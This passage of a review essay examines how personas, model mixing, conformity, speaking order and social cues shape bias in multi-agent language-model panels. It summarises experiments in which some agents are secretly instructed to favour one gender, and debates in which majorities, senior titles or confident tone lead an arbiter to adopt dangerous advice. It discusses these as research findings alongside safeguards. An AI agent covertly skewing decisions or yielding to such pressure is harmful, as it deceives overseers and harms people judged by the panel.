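| Three agents without personas | 83.16% | 0.0759 |
| Three neutral personas | not reported | not reported |

With only the contrasting identities, diff-bias was 0.0748, almost the same as the 0.0744 with a plain prompt. Accuracy was less than three points higher than with the plain prompt, and lower than in the debate without personas. This suggests that giving two agents contrasting identities does not by itself reduce bias, even when both are told to avoid it and a model without a persona makes the final decision.

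Chen and colleagues conclude that the neutral persona keeps the discussion balanced. That may be right, but removing it also left two personas instead of three and cut the number of calls from 13 to nine. Replacing the neutral persona with a third social identity would show whether neutrality mattered or whether any third persona would have the same effect.

The most informative missing test is three neutral personas with the same instructions, number of rounds and final judge. If that version also scored about 0.056, the contrasting identities would be unnecessary, but if it scored about 0.075, they would be helping, though only alongside a neutral persona. The debate without personas doesn't settle this, because its agents were told generally to be unbiased but not specifically to identify and rebut bias.

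### One model in every part

The same model plays the grandfather, the grandson, the neutral member of the public and the final judge. The grandfather's objections therefore come from what the model associates with grandfathers, and may not resemble what an older person would say. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) prompted models to speak as 16 identities, such as "a Black woman" and "a Baby Boomer". It warns that models can misrepresent the groups they speak for and make them seem uniform. And if the model treats a stereotype as fact, it may not object to it under any persona.

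That matters a great deal if a designer presents the result as a decision that older people had a say in, but less if the aim is only to expose the model's own stereotypes, which is how Chen and colleagues describe the purpose of the first round.

The method also requires knowing which identities to contrast. BBQ supplies them with each question, but a loan application doesn't specify whether the relevant contrast is between young and old, men and women, or citizens and immigrants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real identities overlap and suggest more abstract personas, such as an observer alert to gender bias, but they didn't test them.

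Finally, all these results concern multiple-choice questions about fictional people. "Can't be determined" is a good answer when the text doesn't reveal who struggled with a phone, but a triage panel with one bed left has to choose a patient. It is still unknown whether contrasting identities would narrow gaps between social groups in who gets a loan or a hospital bed.

### Different models in place of different identities

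Another way to get disagreement is to use different models without personas. *A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework* (Owens, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) pairs GPT-4 with either Llama 3 70B or GPT-3.5. In the centralized version, GPT-4 answers first, the other model reads that answer and gives its own answer and explanation, and the exchange returns to GPT-4. In the decentralized version, both models answer at the same time and then read each other's responses. In both versions, the discussion ends when the models agree or after three rounds. If they still disagree, GPT-4's answer is used.

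This study did measure fairness, at least in the sense of freedom from stereotypes. It used 5,305 ambiguous BBQ questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. Its bias score looks different from diff-bias but is the same quantity. If $m$ is the number of answers other than "can't be determined", then $1 - \text{Acc} = m/n$ and

$$(1 - \text{Acc})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{stereo}}}{m} - 1\right) = \frac{2\,n_{\text{stereo}} - m}{n} = \frac{n_{\text{stereo}} - n_{\text{counter}}}{n}$$

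The table shows the four kinds of question on which GPT-4 alone had the highest scores.

| Topic | Questions | GPT-4 alone | With Llama, centralized | With Llama, decentralized | With GPT-3.5, centralized | With GPT-3.5, decentralized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 984 | 0.217 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| Religion | 112 | 0.196 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.188 | 0.116 |
| Nationality | 529 | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
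| Physical appearance | 111 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.063 |

Owens and colleagues favour the decentralized version, which beat the centralized one on six of the nine topics when GPT-4 worked with Llama. Some differences are tiny. The score for physical appearance with GPT-3.5 rose from 0.045 to 0.063, which is two more stereotyped answers out of 111. On sexual orientation, the decentralized version reduced the score from 0.013 to zero, a change of one answer out of 77.

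The larger reductions on age, religion and nationality are more convincing, but their cause is uncertain. When GPT-4 worked alone, it had one attempt and had to reply with a single letter, while the discussing models had several attempts and had to explain their answers. The results with GPT-3.5 suggest that this difference mattered. Owens and colleagues chose the questions because GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so it should have been little help, yet working with it still lowered GPT-4's score on age and nationality. GPT-4 might have improved just as much by explaining its answer and then reconsidering it on its own. The study didn't include a pair of GPT-4 agents for comparison, so it can't show that a different model was necessary.

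Okawa's experiments somewhat support mixing models. Groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a weaker one-sided consensus than groups of three identical models.

### Demographically diverse teams

Designers may also hope that a demographically varied team will reason better. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers combined two genders, four age groups, three ethnicities and two types of occupation into 48 personas. Flat teams of three, five or seven agents discussed a question and took a majority vote, while hierarchical teams had a leader who gave instructions and made the final decision. Every team with personas had a matching team without them.

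The study did not measure fairness. It scored teams on how accurately they answered questions about common sense, strategy and social situations and classified hateful posts. Agents also answered questions about their team before and after each task, and GPT-4o rated a sample of the conversations for qualities such as collaboration and coherence. Personas raised these ratings in flat teams but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 percentage points there and 0.3 points in hierarchical teams. The hierarchical result is unreliable because the paper's appendix tables show that teams with a single level of leadership did significantly better with personas on all four tasks.

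These comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity, because adding personas changes a team even if the personas are all alike. Muralidharan and colleagues also compared teams whose personas were more or less varied, and found no consistent pattern. Accuracy rose modestly with diversity in flat teams answering common-sense questions, while on hateful posts the results mainly became more scattered. The personas themselves may explain the average loss. When agents answered questions alone, a persona with one demographic detail raised accuracy by 1.83 points on average, and a persona with all four details lowered it by 0.91, though the effects varied widely.

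Other ways of combining personas may do better. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CHOIR* that harmonizing diverse personas improved reasoning by up to 15.1% on average. But better reasoning can leave disparities unchanged. For example, a classifier of hateful posts could become more accurate overall while still missing more of the abuse aimed at one religion than at another. The teams in Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment classified such posts, so comparing the teams' errors by the group each post attacks would make the experiment a test of fairness.

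## How discussion turns individual leanings into a group result

Agents without roles still influence each other when they talk. They tend to follow majorities, defer to confident messages and give extra weight to whatever they read last. A role can change the group's result by changing an agent's initial leaning or how readily it yields to others. The effect of discussion alone is therefore the baseline for any claim about roles, and it varies between groups.

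### Groups of models with no roles

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, measured this baseline on two financial tasks. Agents read a short profile that stated a person's sex and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year or, in the other task, was a high credit risk to a bank. The agents had no roles, only labels such as "Agent 2". Each group combined different models from 2024 and 2025, usually three, and talked until all agreed or five rounds had passed. There were 12 groups for income and eight for credit risk. Most groups used two formats, one in which agents added to a shared discussion and one in which each agent drafted an answer alone before reading the others' drafts.

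One measure of disparity was the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of men and women whom the system judged correctly. The table shows one income group that did worse than its members and another that did better.

| Members | Members' own gaps | Shared discussion | Drafts first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
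| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |

In their full results, Madigan and colleagues give 37 accuracy gaps for groups, counting each format separately. Most of these lie between the gaps of the group's own members, which is less dramatic than the paper's conclusion that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members' biases.

| Task | Below every member | Within the members' range | Above every member |
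| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Credit risk | 5 | 11 | 0 |

Discussion therefore left the group with a smaller gap than its fairest member more often than it left the group with a larger gap than its least fair member. Compared with individual members' gaps, the group's accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit risk. But the gap between men and women in precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, rose by a median of 6% and 10%. Designers still have to test the whole group, because its members' gaps can vary widely.

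In this comparison, the agents in a group also had to explain their answers, while the single models were told not to. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from writing out reasons, which a single model could also have done.

### Chance and small starting gaps

The income task used only 488 people, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance. Madigan and colleagues don't give the number of men and women. Suppose that 325 were men and 163 were women, and that a model judged 77% of the men and 88% of the women correctly. The standard error of the accuracy gap is then

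$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{325} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{163}} \approx 0.035$$

A measured gap of 0.11 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.18, which covers every figure in the first table.

That overstates the uncertainty about changes in the gap, because the group and its members judged the same people. If discussion changed whether the answer was right for one person in 20, the standard error of the change would be about 0.021. The first group's rise above its worst member, from 0.115 to 0.136, is about one standard error. Wrong answers about seven more men, or right answers about three more women, would produce a rise of that size. The second group's fall below its best member, from 0.095 to 0.077, is slightly smaller. Chance alone could produce several changes like these among 21 income results.

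Whether the shared discussion made the first group more biased also depends on the measure. The group's accuracy gap grew, but its gap in equal opportunity almost disappeared. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the group correctly identified men and women at rates only 0.003 apart, compared with 0.069 to 0.151 for its individual members. Accuracy may be the wrong standard here, because if fewer women than men earn that much, a model that answered "no" for everyone would be more accurate for women without favouring them in any useful sense.

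Madigan and colleagues also warn that, in rare cases, a group amplifies bias by up to a factor of ten. Each increase is a percentage of one member's own gap, so it becomes very large when that gap is close to zero. The tenfold case compares a group's precision gap of 0.256 with the 0.023 gap of its fairest member, Grok 4. The group was still slightly fairer than its least fair member, Claude Sonnet 4, which had a gap of 0.277 on its own.

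The credit risk results include a similar case. GPT-4o Mini alone had an accuracy gap of 0.006, and a group that included it had a gap of 0.044, an increase of more than 600% but less than four percentage points. The paper reports that the 99th percentile of such increases is 131%, which can't be right, because nine of the 48 comparisons in its full results exceed that. Reporting changes in percentage points, with margins of error, would have avoided most of these problems.

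### How a slight leaning becomes a consensus

Discussion can produce a much more one-sided result than the members would have reached separately. Okawa explains when this happens with a model that physicists first developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Suppose that agents must assign a task to either John or Jane, and no answer is correct. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion, from −1 if every agent chooses Jane to 1 if every agent chooses John. In a simplified form, the balance in the next round is

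$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{c\,z\,m_t + h}{T}\right) + \text{random variation}$$

Here $h$ is each agent's own leaning, $c$ is its conformity, $z$ is the number of other agents it reads, and $T$ is the amount of noise in its choices, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The random variation is smaller in larger groups.

For small values, tanh leaves a number almost unchanged. When opinion is nearly balanced, each round therefore multiplies the existing imbalance by about $cz/T$ and adds the agents' own leaning. The imbalance stays modest if $cz/T$ is below 1, but if $cz/T$ is above 1, the imbalance grows each round until almost everyone agrees.

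The next table applies the equation to agents that would each choose John 52.5% of the time on their own ($h/T = 0.05$), ignoring random variation.

| Round | Choosing John, $cz/T = 0.5$ | Choosing John, $cz/T = 1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| Eventually | 55.0% | 93.9% |

Both groups start with the same slight leaning, which a test of single agents might not detect. That leaning hardly affects one group's decisions but determines nearly all of the other's. In a real panel of three to ten agents, random variation blurs the threshold, so agreement rises quickly near it but doesn't jump.

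Okawa tested the model on choices between two meaningless symbols and on Borah and Mihalcea's gendered tasks. The agents had no identities and saw only one another's answers. At low temperatures, groups of GPT-4.1 Nano or Llama 3.1 405B reached near-complete agreement within a few rounds, even when the individual leaning was weak. Higher temperatures prevented this.

The fit is weak in one respect. When Okawa estimated conformity from the transcripts of the gendered tasks, the estimates for the GPT models were negative, meaning that agents moved away from the majority. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1 Nano's strong consensus at low temperatures, unless conformity changes with temperature.

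Low temperature can also produce agreement without any conformity, because $T$ divides the agent's own leaning as well. An agent deciding alone that chooses John 52.5% of the time at $T = 1$ would choose him 88.1% of the time at $T = 0.05$. To show that discussion caused a one-sided result, a study has to compare the last round with the first at the same temperature.

Raising the temperature is a doubtful remedy for a panel that makes decisions about people. It weakens a biased consensus by making every choice more random, so two identical applicants become more likely to get different answers. One alternative, based on Okawa's equation, is to lower $z$ by letting each agent read fewer of the others' answers.

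In the equation, a role that asks an agent to favour women changes $h$, and one that asks it to be agreeable would probably raise $c$. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, most of the consistent effects of identity personas were on $c$, because the personas made agents less willing to switch. The same role could therefore have a large effect in a group near the threshold and almost none in a group far from it.

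### What mixing agents can prevent

Okawa's equation for mixed groups averages the responses of the different types of agent. Because the types tip at different points, the group moves more gradually and can settle on partial agreement.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the agents disagree. Suppose that in the group with $cz/T = 1.5$, half the members would choose John 52.5% of the time and the other half would choose Jane 52.5% of the time. These leanings cancel out, but the equation predicts that about 93% of the agents will still end up on one side, determined at random. If each half would choose its own side 90% of the time, the group stays evenly split. By this reasoning, mildly contrasting roles would not prevent a one-sided consensus, while strongly contrasting roles would produce a deadlock that the voting rule or a judge has to break.

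That is still only a prediction about roles. Okawa's model allows the types to be personas, but Okawa tested mixtures of different models and of different temperatures. In the mixed-model groups described earlier, the final balance of opinion ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 as Okawa varied the leaning, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical agents. Some of this narrowing may come simply from averaging models that lean different ways.

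Mixing temperatures had a smaller effect. In a panel that recommended investments, the share of money in American stocks fell from 91.8% to 89.8% when the temperatures were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 instead of 1.5 throughout. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Agents told to favour one gender

The effect of a biased instruction to one agent may shrink or grow as other agents handle the case. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a system that predicted which students would fail a mathematics course. They told some of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases without revealing that they were doing so. In other runs, the instructions favoured male students.

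To measure the result, Wu and colleagues defined Favor Bias Strength. Let $b$ be the predicted failure rate without the biased instruction and $r$ the rate with it, for the favoured group $f$ and the other group $o$:

$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

Suppose the system at first predicts failure for 30% of women and 25% of men. When instructed to favour women, it predicts failure for 20% of women and 29% of men. The score is $(0.30 - 0.20) + (0.29 - 0.25) = 0.14$. Leniency towards women accounts for 0.10 of this shift, and harshness towards men accounts for the other 0.04.

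The score measures how far an instruction moved the predictions, not how unfair they became. If the system had started by predicting failure for 40% of women and 25% of men, the same shift of 0.14 would have reduced the gap from 15 points to one.

The largest pipeline used three language-model agents and an ordinary statistical model. The first agent described the patterns in past results, and the second used that description to estimate each student's risk. The statistical model made its own prediction, and the third agent, a judge, decided the cases in which the second agent and the statistical model disagreed. The table shows the scores when the instruction favoured women, with the bootstrap standard error for the last column.

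| Model | Predictor only | Explainer only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 ± 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 ± 0.031 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 ± 0.023 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 ± 0.050 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 ± 0.038 |

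Wu and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems amplify bias by more than the sum of their parts. Gemini 3 clearly did, with a score almost twice the sum. GPT-5.4 also exceeded its sum, but well within the margin of error, and the other three models fell below theirs by amounts that could be chance. The test set had only 79 students. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 649 students of Portuguese, a fifth of them in the test set, Gemini 3 scored 0.140 against a sum of 0.113, a difference within the margin of error. One model's result on one dataset is not enough to establish that multi-agent systems generally amplify bias this way.

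The structure of the pipeline may explain the Gemini 3 result. The judge acts only when the predictor and the statistical model disagree. If they disagree in 5% of cases, a biased judge can change at most 5% of the outcomes. A biased predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge. If disagreements rise to 40%, the same judge can distort eight times as many decisions. Two biased agents can therefore do more damage together than separately, even if neither persuades the other.

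The statistical model was also a safeguard while most of the agents were unbiased. With only the predictor biased, the average score was 0.054 in this pipeline, compared with 0.205 in a simpler one that had no statistical model or judge. The safeguard worked because prompt instructions could not influence the statistical model, though a model trained on discriminatory records would introduce its own bias.

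### Who speaks last

An agent's place in the discussion can matter as much as its instructions. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had agents answer a question, read all the answers in a fixed order and then revise their own. The agents had no personas, and "role" in this paper means a position in the order.

In the most extreme test, Qwen2.5-7B read 40 right and 40 wrong answers to each of three logic puzzles. Its accuracy on the puzzles was 0%, 4% and 2% when the wrong answers came last, and 94%, 100% and 78% when the right answers came last. The number of right and wrong answers was the same in both conditions, so only the order can explain the difference. On one puzzle, adding nine wrong answers after 40 right ones cut accuracy from 100% to 48%.

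Ordinary debates showed smaller effects. With ten agents, placing the agents with the right answer last raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.2% to 90.4%. Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. Stronger models had less room to improve, so these results don't show whether the stronger models are also less sensitive to order.

Because a designer doesn't normally know which answer is right, Zhang and colleagues put the majority's answer last. This raised accuracy by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and two points for GPT-4o-mini. The method makes sense for logic puzzles, where independent agreement is evidence that an answer is right. It could backfire if the agents share a prejudice, because the shared view would get both the most votes and the most influential position.

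This study shows why tests of roles or identity labels need the counterbalancing described earlier, although it did not measure fairness. If an auditor always speaks last, its place in the speaking order may explain part of any change in the panel's decisions.

### Majorities, titles and confident language

Agents also respond to social cues that have no bearing on whether an argument is right. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 questions, each paired with a mix of safe and dangerous advice from the web. Agents debated what to recommend, and an arbiter read the transcript and decided. A single model that read only the evidence never adopted the dangerous advice. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted it after a debate, with DeepSeek's chat model in every role.

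| Debate | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Most agents defend the dangerous advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| An agent with a senior title defends it | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Its defenders sound certain, the others hesitant | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Both sides sound equally certain | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the five-agent teams had the same number of agents on each side and differed only in tone. The result for senior titles is harder to interpret because the prompts told the other agents to defer to the senior one, so the 86% partly reflects agents following instructions. It is still a reason for caution about functional roles, because a designer who names one agent "lead reviewer" and tells the rest to respect its judgement creates much the same arrangement.

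The safeguards had three parts. Before seeing the debate, the arbiter read the evidence and committed to a decision. It then read a transcript from which the researchers had removed names, titles and expressions of certainty. Finally, it could change its decision only if the debate revealed evidence it had overlooked. Simply telling the arbiter to resist social pressure worked badly. When most agents defended the dangerous advice, 81% of the arbiter's answers were too malformed to use.

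Mao and colleagues call early commitment the indispensable part. When they tested each component separately, removing early commitment raised the worst rate of dangerous advice from 5% to 16%. That is still far below the 100% of an ordinary debate, so the other safeguards must account for much of the improvement. Because a single model already rejected the dangerous advice every time, early commitment mostly restored an answer that was available before the debate began.

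This experiment measured dangerous advice, not unequal treatment. Whether committing first would make a panel fairer depends on where the bias comes from. If a lending panel's arbiter initially judges applications evenly but then defers to a confident, prejudiced agent, committing first should help. If the arbiter's own first judgement already favours one group, committing first would make that preference harder for other agents to correct. Redacting the file before the arbiter commits, as in the masking pipelines described earlier, would reduce that risk.
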